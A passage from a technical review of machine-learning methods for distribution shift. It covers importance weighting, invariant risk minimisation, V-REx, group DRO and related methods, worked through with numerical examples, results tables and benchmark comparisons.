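Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of importance weighting to the loss function rather than the size of the network. When the loss has an exponential tail, multiplying an example's loss by k is the same as lowering its score by ln k, which becomes negligible as scores grow. They propose a loss with a polynomial tail. In their experiments, this loss is a scaled logistic loss when z, the score multiplied by the label, is below 1, and 1/z^α above that.

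With α = 1, the loss on the two points is k/(a + b) + 1/(a − b) once both are in the tail. It is lowest when (a + b)/(a − b) = √k. For k = 256, this puts the boundary at −15/17, or about −0.88, however large the slope becomes.

Importance weights can have a lasting effect without making the right correction. Wang and colleagues analyse two clusters of points, one for each class, with τ times as many training examples in one class as in the other and equal numbers in the test. The usual importance weight for the smaller class is τ, but their guarantee requires a weight of about τ³. With an imbalance of 10 to 1, that means 1,000 instead of 10. The ratio between the two classes' total gradients is proportional to τ/w^(1/3), where w is the weight of the smaller class, so the gradients balance when w is about τ³. With this weight, the test error can go to zero in cases where the max-margin classifier's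 error stays above 1/8. But the weighted loss no longer estimates the target loss, so the usual derivation of importance weighting does not justify the result.

Experiments compared a weighted polynomial loss with weighted cross-entropy on images of 5,000 cats and 500 dogs, and on CelebA face photographs divided by hair colour and gender into groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33. Training continued after every network had reached 100% training accuracy. The polynomial loss did better in every comparison, by up to 9 percentage points. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased the benefit.

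Early stopping improved results with both losses. Wang and colleagues chose the stopping point by weighted accuracy on held-out data, where weights remain informative because the network does not fit every example. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also a strong alternative.

Weights can lose their effect even when the loss has no exponential tail. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for squared error in linear models with more features than examples. The result covers any method that minimises a weighted average of losses, including group DRO, which changes the weights during training.

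Each gradient step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 1) with label 1 and (0, 1, 1) with label 2. The parameters (0, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) both fit perfectly, but gradient descent starting from zero can reach only combinations of the two inputs. The only combination that fits both labels is (0, 1, 1), so training ends there under any positive importance weights.

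Very wide networks behave almost like linear models, and Zhai and colleagues prove that the difference between weighted and unweighted training goes to zero as width increases. L2 regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the training fit noticeably worse. With squared error, if the network is wide enough and the average training loss stays below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε.

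These results assume training without early stopping, and ordinary networks may not behave like very wide ones. Zhai and colleagues also do not prove such a theorem for neural networks trained with unregularised cross-entropy, because the networks' parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation no longer holds.

### Class weights and covariate shift

Most of the experiments above weight classes or groups, as one would for label shift or subpopulation imbalance, but they are still relevant to covariate shift. If the picture determines whether the animal is a cat or a dog, then for every picture of a cat, p_target(x)/p_source(x) equals the frequency of cats in the target data divided by their frequency in the source data, so the class weights are exact importance weights. The same applies to the faces if each photograph determines both hair colour and gender. These experiments do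 not test weights that vary between pictures of the same class, or weights that researchers have to estimate from the inputs.

The difference is greater when labels are uncertain. Label shift then changes the correct probabilities, as in the spam example, so a network that ignores the class weights gets those probabilities wrong. Under covariate shift, ignoring the weights does harm only if weighting would have made the network more accurate on inputs that are common in the target.

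In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) tried to test covariate shift directly. The single-author preprint repeats Byrd and Lipton's cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three random initialisations, 500 epochs and weight ratios of up to 128:1. The effect of the weights disappeared after about 230 epochs. On balanced data, L2 regularisation preserved some of the effect, but dropout did not. With unequal numbers of cats and dogs, L2 regularisation did not help either.

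To test weighting under covariate shift, Vo trained networks to separate animals from vehicles and changed the proportions of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks. This is a suitable test because the correct weights vary within each class. But accuracy was about 50.3% with weights, without weights and without any shift, no better than chance, so the experiment can't be used to judge weighting. Vo suggests that cats and dogs have too little in common for a network to learn them as one class. Since Byrd and Lipton's network of the same design could tell cats from dogs more than 80% of the time, a fault in the set-up seems more likely.

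### Weighting in a learned representation

Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, avoid weighting the whole network. Their method has three stages:

1. Learn a representation R(x) from labelled source data.
2. Estimate the density ratio between target and source representations, using a source-versus-target classifier.
3. Keep the representation and the weights fixed, and train a small weighted predictor on R(x).

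A representation with fewer dimensions makes the ratio easier to estimate. Their bounds on the error of the estimated weights fall as m^(−β/(2β+d)) for m unlabelled inputs, where d is the number of dimensions and β measures how smooth the logarithm of the ratio is. With β = 2, halving the bound takes 2⁵² times as many inputs when using 100 input features, but only about 23 times as many when using a five-dimensional representation.

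The weights also vary less, because each one is the average of the original weights over all source inputs with the same representation. In one of Jiao and colleagues' models, only one feature affects the label, but the others shift too. Each irrelevant feature with a shift of strength τ multiplies the leading error of input-space weighting by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such features with τ = 0.9 increase it about elevenfold, even with accurate weights, and weighting in the representation avoids this increase.

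#### What the representation may lose

These gains depend on a sufficient representation, as defined earlier. If R(x) loses information about the label, p(y|R(x)) can differ between source and target even though p(y|x) is the same. Jiao and colleagues measure the mismatch by

b = E_target |p_source(y = 1|R(x)) − p_target(y = 1|R(x))|

If the predictor's scores are between −B and B, the weighted source loss can differ from the target loss by up to B·b, even with perfect weights for the representation.

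Suppose the representation of the selected digits keeps only colour. Half the pictures are green in both the 90% training environment and the test environment, so every importance weight computed on the representation is 1. But a green picture has label 1 with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in the test, so b is 0.8. Weighted training then learns the usual colour rule, which has 10% test accuracy.

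Weights computed from the original pictures remain correct for any fixed representation. Here they would make the predictor learn the opposite rule, which is right 90% of the time in the test. Computing the weights from the representation therefore reduces variance but risks a bias that weights computed from the original pictures don't have.

Jiao and colleagues prove that a representation that is sufficient on the source is also sufficient on the target if the density ratio is bounded above and away from zero. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' result for equal support. However, one cannot measure b directly without target labels.

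#### Results with small and pretrained networks

The table shows the target accuracy that Jiao and colleagues reported, averaged over ten runs. All three methods use a learned representation. Circle and Moon are simulated datasets in which biased sampling creates covariate shift. Office-Caltech contains object photographs from four sources, and its shift may include changes in p(y|x).

| Dataset | No weights | Weights from the inputs | Weights from the representation |
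| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle | 95.2% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Moon | 84.8% | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| Blood | 63.0% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| Breast cancer | 90.6% | 90.6% | 92.2% |
| Haberman | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
| Office-Caltech | 66.7% | 67.2% | 68.9% |

Weighting in the representation did best on all six datasets, but some gains are small. The gap on Breast cancer equals one example in a test set of 64. The experiments also used power weights, with an exponent set separately for each dataset, whereas the theorems are about full weights.

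Jiao and colleagues' weighted method did better than ERM without pretraining but worse with it. Across ten transfers between the Office-Caltech sources, networks that started from random parameters averaged 51% with the weighted method and 33% with ERM. Networks that started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, averaged 78% with the weighted method and 87% with ERM, and the weighted method did worse on eight of the ten transfers.

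This does not prove that the weights themselves did harm, because the method also learns its representation with a different objective, which may have discarded useful pretrained features. Jiao and colleagues did not report a version with the same pretrained representation but no weights. Pretraining improved ERM by 54 points, three times the weighted method's advantage over ERM without pretraining. The starting point also matters in Zhai and colleagues' theory because, in their setting, the starting point and the training examples determine where training ends, regardless of the weights.

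BERT and the ResNets are small by current standards. With brief fine-tuning, importance weights would probably still have some influence on a large pretrained model, as they would on BERT, but good pretrained features may leave less error for the weights to correct.

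## Do methods against spurious features help under covariate shift?

Methods against spurious features compare several environments or groups within the training data and look for a model that works in all of them. Most use no target data. Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is already the same in every environment, so such a method may have no spurious feature to remove. Some can still help because they also reweight parts of the data. Others leave the model unchanged or make it worse.

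### How the methods work

IRM divides a model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that takes Φ(x) as its input. With Rₑ for the average loss in environment e, it chooses Φ and w to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best classifier on Φ in every environment

In the original Coloured MNIST, suppose Φ keeps only colour and the classifier outputs a score of s for green and −s for red. With cross-entropy loss, the best s is ln 9, or about 2.2, in the environment where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and ln 4, or about 1.4, in the other. No s is best in both, so the constraint excludes this representation. If Φ keeps only shape, the best score is ln 3, or about 1.1, in both environments.

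Enforcing the constraint exactly is difficult because every check involves another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a simpler version, which fixes the classifier at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient is zero if scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. IRM assumes that some useful representation has the same best classifier in every environment, and that the training environments differ enough to rule out representations that don't.

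*Variance risk extrapolation* (V-REx), introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020), instead penalises differences in loss between environments:

Σₑ Rₑ + β Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

A colour rule that assigns probability 0.85 to the label indicated by colour has a cross-entropy loss of 0.34 in one training environment and 0.51 in the other. The best shape rule has a loss of 0.56 in both. The shape rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective only if β, the weight on the variance penalty, is above about 37. V-REx assumes that a model using only invariant features performs equally well in every environment.

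Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group, max R_g over groups g. It assumes that the target is a mixture of the groups, and its result depends heavily on how the groups are defined. If they are the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, group DRO selects the colour rule, which has a worst-group loss of 0.51, over the shape rule. In the V-REx experiments, this version scored 22.3% in the test, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 68.7% for V-REx, although some of the reported scores came from settings tuned on the test data. If the groups are the four combinations of colour and label, group DRO selects the shape rule, because the colour rule is wrong on every image in two of the groups and has a loss of 1.90 there.

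Balanced retraining of the last layer takes a network trained with ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and refits the last layer on a dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. In a balanced dataset, colour carries no information about the label, so relying on it does not help the new layer predict the label. Retraining takes little compute, and only the retraining data need group labels. The method requires the frozen layers to contain the invariant feature, which they may not if the spurious feature was enough to fit the source data.

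### When the model class contains the true function

Under covariate shift, a single function m gives the best prediction at each input in every environment. If the model class contains m, then m minimises the loss in every environment, so it satisfies IRM's constraint and is also the function that ERM estimates.

Ahuja and colleagues used this fact to compare the amounts of data that the two methods need. Their Proposition 4 assumes squared error, bounded losses, full support in every environment and a finite number |H| of candidate functions, one of which is m. To bring the loss within ν of the minimum with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

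ERM: (8L²/ν²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples

IRM: the larger of (8L²/ν²) ln(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2/δ) examples

Here L bounds the loss, L′ bounds its gradient with respect to w, and ε is the penalty that IRM tolerates. The last expression does not depend on |H|, so with many candidates the other expression usually determines how many examples are needed. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM then needs about 4% more examples than ERM. Both numbers are upper bounds, so the difference does not prove that ERM is better.

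When features are confounded or anticausal, ERM keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. Ahuja and colleagues prove that in these cases IRM comes within √ε of the ideal weights of a linear model after (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ) examples, if the environments are diverse enough. The number of environments their theorem requires grows as nᵖ, where n is the number of input dimensions and p is the degree of the polynomial relating the label to the invariant features. With 100 dimensions and a quadratic relation, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

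Their experiments used four versions of Coloured MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images and ten trials at each size. In the covariate-shift version, where they selected digits by colour and label, IRM and ERM had similar test errors. IRM did better on the other three: the original, the confounded version, and a hybrid in which colour depends sometimes on the label and sometimes on whether the label was flipped. On the confounded version, IRM's test error was 45% and ERM's was about 70%, so even IRM was only slightly better than guessing.

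#### A bottleneck on information

The two methods have similar errors on the selected digits, but Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify this dataset as a failure for both. They attribute the failure to *fully informative* invariant features, meaning that once these features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Shape is fully informative in the selected digits but not in the original Coloured MNIST. They expect invariant features to be fully informative in most datasets labelled by people.

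Their explanation uses a version of Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point task in which x_inv, x_sp and the label are each 0 or 1. A linear classifier predicts 1 if

w_inv·x_inv + w_sp·x_sp > (w_inv + w_sp)/2

Any weights with w_inv > |w_sp| classify every example correctly in every environment. If the loss is the error rate, each of these classifiers satisfies IRM's constraint, however many environments are added. But they behave differently if x_sp takes a new value. With weights of 1 and ½, an input with x_inv = 0 and x_sp = 3 gets a score of 1.5, above the threshold of 0.75, so it is misclassified. This is consistent with Proposition 4, which assumes that no environment contains inputs outside the support of the others.

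The proposed remedy is an *information bottleneck*, a constraint that favours representations with less information. If x_sp agrees with the label 90% of the time, a score that uses both features takes four values and has an entropy of about 1.47 bits, while a score that uses only x_inv takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. Both classify the training data perfectly, so the bottleneck favours the score that uses only x_inv.

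Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with IRM works in linear classification whether or not the invariant features are fully informative. When they are fully informative, the spurious features are redundant and the bottleneck can remove them, so the proof lets them take new values in the target, such as the 3 above. But it requires the invariant features to stay within their training support. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success if the target contains values of the invariant features that appear in no training environment.

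### When the model class is too simple

The agreement between IRM and ERM depends on the model class containing the true function. A constructed example shows what can happen when it doesn't. Its two training environments, equal in size, are the earlier source and target distributions for y = x². The inputs 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 in the first environment, and 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 in the second. The labels have no noise, and the model is a straight line f(x) = ax + b.

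ERM chooses the line 2x − 0.45, which has a mean squared error of 0.2475 in both environments. For IRM with the classifier fixed at 1, the gradient is zero only if the average of f(x)² equals the average of f(x)y. That gives one equation for each environment:

0.85a² + 1.3ab + b² = 1.25a + 0.85b

2.25a² + 2.7ab + b² = 4.05a + 2.25b

Only two lines satisfy both. One is the zero predictor, with a = b = 0, and the other is about −0.173x + 0.321.

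| Predictor | Error in the first environment | Error in the second environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, 2x − 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| IRM, −0.173x + 0.321 | 1.99 | 7.63 |
| Zero predictor | 2.05 | 7.65 |
| ERM or IRM with a quadratic term | 0 | 0 |

IRM picks the second line, even though it slopes the wrong way, because its total error is slightly lower than the zero predictor's. ERM's line violates the constraint because multiplying its predictions by about 0.87 in the first environment and 1.05 in the second would improve them.

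The problem remains if the classifier can also adjust the intercept. The best line is 1.63x − 0.21 in the first environment and 2.37x − 0.95 in the second, so no linear representation that uses x has the same best classifier in both. Ignoring x does not help, because the best constants also differ, at 0.85 and 2.25.

IRM thus treats x like a spurious feature, because the best straight-line relation between x and y differs between environments even though p(y|x) is the same. Adding a quadratic term makes IRM and ERM agree, since both can then fit y = x² exactly. When the penalty strength λ is small, IRM's line stays close to ERM's, and it changes drastically only as λ becomes large.

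V-REx and group DRO keep the line 2x − 0.45 because its errors in the two environments are already equal and every other line has a higher average error. These methods make a difference if the environments contribute unequal amounts of data. If 90% of the examples come from the first environment, ERM fits about 1.73x − 0.26, with errors of 0.194 and 0.391. V-REx and group DRO still choose 2x − 0.45, which reduces the larger error to 0.2475. There is no spurious feature here, so the benefit comes entirely from giving the smaller environment more influence.

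A related problem occurs in networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A node's label may depend on neighbours up to a certain number of links away. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the network combines information over the wrong number of links, the best weight on the invariant features differs between environments. IRM's constraint can then reject a model that uses only invariant features, much as it rejects the straight line. Even if the network can learn the right number of links, the IRM penalty may not be enough to make it do so.

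ERM, IRM and V-REx averaged 57.7%, 57.6% and 58.5% across four graph datasets under covariate shift, and 59.6%, 59.5% and 59.8% under conditional shift. Wang and colleagues also prove that IRM and V-REx find the invariant features in a version of their model without a graph, so this particular explanation does not apply to photographs.

### Does equalising the loss protect against covariate shift?

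*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* argues that V-REx protects against covariate shift and IRM does not. Under covariate shift, the relation between the whole input and the label is already stable, so there is no reason to expect that enforcing invariance alone will improve on ERM. But a model with limited capacity, such as the straight line trained on unequal environments, has to give up accuracy on some inputs to be accurate on others. Equalising the losses across environments keeps it from giving up too much accuracy on inputs that are rare in the training data.

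The word "extrapolation" refers to a second version, MM-REx. Group DRO considers weighted averages of the environments' losses with weights that are never negative. MM-REx allows weights down to some negative limit λ_min, as long as they add up to 1, and minimises

(1 − mλ_min) maxₑ Rₑ + λ_min Σₑ Rₑ

where m is the number of environments. With λ_min = 0 this is group DRO. In Coloured MNIST, a weight of 8 on the environment with 80% agreement and −7 on the one with 90% gives an agreement of 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, exactly as in the test environment. The colour rule's loss, extrapolated in the same way, is 1.72, far above the shape rule's 0.56. MM-REx can therefore anticipate a shift that continues in the direction in which the training environments already differ. If they differ only in p(x), it extrapolates that difference instead, although far enough out some inputs would need negative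 probabilities.

The experiments added covariate shift to Coloured MNIST by varying the balance of classes, of particular digits, or of two shades of each colour between the training environments. V-REx outperformed IRM in all three cases. The experiments also tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, to check that IRM's settings were not to blame. At some strong imbalances IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials. Such low success rates would make V-REx hard to tune without labels from the target. The relation between colour and label still changed in these datasets, so the experiments tested a mixture of shifts and not covariate shift alone.

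#### Uneven noise

V-REx cannot distinguish an environment where the model does badly from one where the task is harder. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong for one kind of digit and 40% for another. In environment A, 80% of the digits are of the first kind, and in environment B 20% are. A model that always predicts the more likely label from shape has an error of 16% in A and 34% in B. The model uses shape correctly in both environments, but V-REx penalises the difference in error and may select a model that uses colour instead.

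Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, identify this as a general problem when the distribution of the invariant features changes between environments. Their solution (WRI) is to compare weighted losses. When comparing two environments, it multiplies the loss of each example by the probability of its invariant features in the *other* environment:

R_AB = E_A[p_B(x_inv) ℓ] and R_BA = E_B[p_A(x_inv) ℓ]

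The training objective then penalises (R_AB − R_BA)² instead of the variance of the ordinary losses. In the example, R_AB for the shape model is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08, and R_BA is also 0.08, so the penalty is zero.

These weights resemble importance weights, but they depend only on the invariant features. Wong and colleagues point out that weighting one environment to match the distribution of the *whole* input in another can make an invariant model look non-invariant. Multiplying by a probability avoids the very large weights that a density ratio can produce. Inputs that occur in only one environment get a weight of zero in the comparison.

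For a linear regression model with anticausal spurious features, Wong and colleagues prove that equal weighted losses force the weights on the spurious features to zero. The proof requires more environments than spurious features and excludes degenerate cases, such as weights that are all zero. They say IRM would also find the invariant features in this kind of problem with unlimited data, but expect it to need more examples. IRM's penalty uses the average gradient over an environment, so a violation that affects only a few examples produces a weak signal.

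The methods were tested on a version of Coloured MNIST where the amount of label noise depended on the digit, then on a second version where the mix of digits also differed between environments. The table gives accuracy in the test environment, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Uneven noise | Uneven noise and a different mix of digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
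| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

V-REx lost nine points when the mix of digits changed, and WRI lost almost none. In a simplified version with two features, digit and colour, the V-REx penalty on the second dataset was 0.0011 for a model that used only the digit and 0.0004 for one that used only colour, so V-REx favoured the wrong model.

This is good evidence against equalising unweighted losses when noise is uneven, but weaker evidence that WRI would work in practice. The experiments chose between models using labelled validation data from the test environment, which a user would not normally have. Computing the weights also requires the distribution of the invariant features, and nobody knows those features in advance. WRI alternates between estimating this distribution and training the model, with no proof that this converges. On real photographs, its advantage over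 ERM was small.

### Reweighting by group

Group DRO and balanced retraining both reweight the data. Balanced retraining gives every group the same total weight. Group DRO chooses the weights during training, and with a convex loss its solution minimises a weighted sum of the group risks, Σ q_g R_g, for some group weights q_g. If the shift changes only the group frequencies and not the distribution of examples within each group, the correct importance weight is the same for every example in a group. Reweighting by group can then correct the shift without any data from the target.

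The digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected meet this condition if the groups are the combinations of colour and label, because the test environment contains the same four groups in different proportions. A move from city streets to a motorway does not meet it, because no mixture of groups from the city data contains motorway speeds. Like other importance weights, group weights may have little lasting effect in a network that fits every training example. Retraining only the last layer can avoid this problem if that layer is too simple to fit all the examples.

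Zhou and colleagues use a version of group DRO that limits each group's weight to 1/α times its share of the training data, which is five times its share when α = 0.2. In an equal mix of the two training environments, pictures whose colour disagrees with their label make up 15% of the selected digits. They could therefore count for at most 75% of the training loss, although they make up 90% of the test. That is still more than the 50% at which colour becomes useless for predicting the label.

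#### Groups that do not capture the shift

Zhou and colleagues show that group DRO can fail when each group mixes examples that should get more weight with examples that should get less. In their illustration, a spurious feature S and the label Y are each 0 or 1. The training data have two groups of equal size, and S = 0 and S = 1 are equally common in each group.

| | Probability of Y = 1 when S = 0 | Probability of Y = 1 when S = 1 |
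| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mixture with weight q on group 1 | q/2 | (1 + q)/2 |

In the mixture, the two probabilities differ by 0.5 whatever the value of q, so no choice of group weights can make S and Y independent. Giving group 2 more weight adds examples with S = 1 and Y = 0, which contradict the shortcut, but also examples with S = 0 and Y = 0, which support it.

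They built the same conflict into CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair and gender was the spurious feature. One group contained all 1,387 blond men, 1,387 dark-haired men and 48,749 dark-haired women. Giving that group more weight to help the blond men would also strengthen the association between women and dark hair. The other group contained equal numbers of blond and dark-haired women, but all 65,487 of its men had dark hair.

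They did something similar with MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Their third task was detecting abusive and hateful tweets, with dialect as the spurious feature. For this task, the "imperfect" groups were the dialects, without the labels. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of the clean partition, in which each group is one combination of label and spurious feature.

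| Training method | CelebA | MultiNLI | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 40.1% | 70.8% | 34.3% |
| Balanced sampling, clean groups | 86.8% | 67.0% | 55.4% |
| Group DRO, clean groups | 86.1% | 77.9% | 56.0% |
| Balanced sampling, imperfect groups | 44.2% | 67.3% | 26.1% |
| Group DRO, imperfect groups | 42.9% | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Group-conditional DRO, imperfect groups | 82.9% | 75.3% | 48.4% |

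With clean groups, group DRO more than doubled ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 92.3%. With imperfect groups, it was hardly better than ERM on any of the three tasks. Balanced sampling was less reliable, since it did worse than ERM on MultiNLI even with clean groups.

The last row is Zhou and colleagues' own method, which also gives more weight to individual examples with high losses inside each group. It can therefore emphasise the blond men without emphasising the dark-haired women who share their group. It recovered most of the lost accuracy on CelebA, but its average accuracy was lower, at 89.3%. When the tweets were grouped by automatically clustering their text, its worst-group accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 32.8% for group DRO. Zhou and colleagues still needed the clean groups in the validation data to choose between models, so their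 method reduces but does not eliminate the need for group labels.

### When dropping a feature costs accuracy

Removing a feature can do harm under covariate shift even if the feature is not a cause of the label. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a case where some of the causes are missing from the data. In their running example,

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

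where C₁, C₂ and both noise terms are independent with variance 1. The model can observe C₂ and X but not C₁. X does not cause Y, but it is a *proxy* for C₁, meaning that it carries indirect information about it.

The best prediction from C₂ alone is C₂ itself, with a mean squared error of 2. The best prediction from C₂ and X is (3C₂ + X)/2, with an error of 1.5. Whether to keep X after a shift depends on what has changed. The formulas in the table follow from their model if one keeps the original weights.

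| Change | Error without X | Error with X | Kind of shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variance of C₂ increases | 2 | 1.5 | Covariate shift |
| Mean of C₁ moves by δ | 2 + δ² | 1.5 + δ²/4 | Conditional shift |
| X gains extra noise with variance δ² | 2 | 1.5 + δ²/4 | Conditional shift |

Under covariate shift, dropping X raises the error by a third and brings no benefit. When the mean of C₁ moves, dropping X makes the model more sensitive to the shift, even though the relation between X and Y has changed. Dropping X is better only when X has extra noise and δ² is above 2. Always removing unstable or non-causal features would therefore be wrong in the first two cases.

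A method that accepts only sets of features with a stable relation to Y may also find none. This happens when the mean of C₁ varies between the training environments, because Y then has no stable relation to C₂, to X, or to the two together. The method may then fall back on predicting a constant, as Zuo and Wang report happened to an invariance-based method in their study of bicycle hire.

They propose using the unlabelled inputs from each new environment to choose which features to use there. The method learns to make this choice from many training environments, including some where the proxy has become unreliable. In the running example, if the variance of X increases greatly relative to that of C₂, this suggests extra noise in X, so the method can drop it.

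But unlabelled inputs cannot always show whether the model should keep X. If the variance of C₁ increases by 4, the observed distribution of C₂ and X is the same as if X had gained noise with variance 4. The error with X is 2.5 in both cases, but the error without X is 6 in the first and 2 in the second, so the model should keep X only in the first. Zuo and Wang acknowledge that no summary of the inputs is enough in cases like this. Their method improved on fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, but the gains were small in one application, predicting income from census data.

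### Limits on learning what to remove

Even when a spurious feature should be removed, finding it may take more data, more varied environments or more computing time than is available. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which an exhaustive search can identify the one invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but takes exponential time. They prove that no fast algorithm can do the same if a certain search problem for sparse patterns is hard. They assume this hardness rather than deriving it from an established result. The constructed problems are also worst cases, so the theorem does not imply that ordinary datasets are this difficult.

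Their results on the variety of environments are more relevant to practice. Let γ measure how much the spurious features' relation to the label differs between environments. In a linear model with d input dimensions, of which k are invariant, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²)

where |E| is the number of environments. Halving γ therefore has to be made up for with four times as many examples, and if γ is zero, no amount of data is enough. Many similar environments can be worth less than a few different ones. Their general condition for identifying the invariant features also requires at least d − k + 1 environments, or 17 if there are 20 dimensions and four are invariant. Fewer can be enough when the spurious features vary in a simpler way.

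This theory assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. It therefore excludes the shift that causes problems for V-REx in Wong and colleagues' experiments, and offers little evidence about how well removing spurious features works when covariate shift also occurs.

In simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. The evidence from image datasets is harder to interpret. With 500 training images from a version of Coloured MNIST, IRM scored 72% on shifted data, ERM 69% and a network trained on greyscale images 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91%, 90% and 93%. A model using only shape can reach at most 75% on the original dataset, so the labels in this version must have been less noisy, and a model gains less from using colour when labels are less noisy.

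On CelebA, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 82% in a low-diversity setting to 90% in a high-diversity one, but ERM's rose more, from 76% to 89%. The high-diversity setting also had a much weaker spurious correlation, which would help any method, including one that doesn't use the environments.

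## What do benchmarks show about matching the method to the shift?

If different shifts need different remedies, the method designed for one kind of shift should do best on a benchmark that isolates that shift. Four large comparisons from 2020 to 2023 offer evidence for and against this prediction. It clearly held on Coloured MNIST, where methods designed for spurious features did much better than ordinary training (ERM). On photographs and tabular data, most specialised methods performed about as well as ERM, and pretraining or an additional input often helped more than changing the algorithm.

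### ERM under equal tuning

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) gave every method the same network and the same number of tuning attempts. The first version of DomainBed, their test suite, had seven image datasets and nine algorithms, including ERM, IRM and group DRO with the environments as groups. They held out one environment at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings per algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

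No algorithm tested beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one percentage point. ERM with a 50-layer ResNet and strong data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour changes) also outperformed the best published results found for comparison. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, it scored 85.7%, versus 84.5% for the best earlier method.

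Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Coloured MNIST is the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment affects the true relation between image and label. In the other six, p(y|x) is probably stable, so ERM and IRM should perform similarly if the network is flexible enough. ERM can still be unreliable in such cases. On Terra Incognita, which contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it scored 47.2% at new locations, and nobody knows how much better a method could do without data from those locations.

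The result on Coloured MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. The table gives accuracy averaged over all choices of test environment, so its Coloured MNIST figures are not comparable with those for the 10% environment alone.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
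| One training environment at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Labelled examples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could use test labels to choose settings. When colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, settings that let the network use colour score better on held-out training examples, even if the algorithm is IRM. Holding out one of two training environments leaves IRM with a single environment and nothing to compare it with. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider an algorithm incomplete unless it comes with a way to choose its settings.

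### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Averaging results over mixed datasets could hide that a method does well on one kind of shift and badly on another. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) tests this by dividing datasets according to what happens to features that do not cause the label, such as background or colour. Under *diversity shift*, some values of these features occur only in the training distribution or only in the test distribution. Under *correlation shift*, the values occur in both, but their relation to the label changes.

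Let p be the training distribution, q the test distribution and z a value of the non-causal features. For discrete features, the definitions are

D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over values that occur in only one distribution

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, summed over values that occur in both

Both measures are between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the influence of values that are rare in either distribution.

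Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test, and half the images in each set are green. For a green image, the probability of label 1 falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and the probability of label 0 rises by the same amount. These changes are reversed for red images, so D_cor is ½ × (½ × 1.6 + ½ × 1.6) = 0.8. Both colours appear in both sets, so D_div is 0.

These numbers are the same for the original Coloured MNIST, where p(y|x) changes, and for the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected, where it does not. Correlation shift can therefore occur with or without conditional shift. Ye and colleagues assume that one fixed rule assigns a label to every input in both distributions. Under that assumption, p(y|x) never changes, and both of their shifts are forms of covariate shift. The original Coloured MNIST, which they use as a benchmark, violates the assumption.

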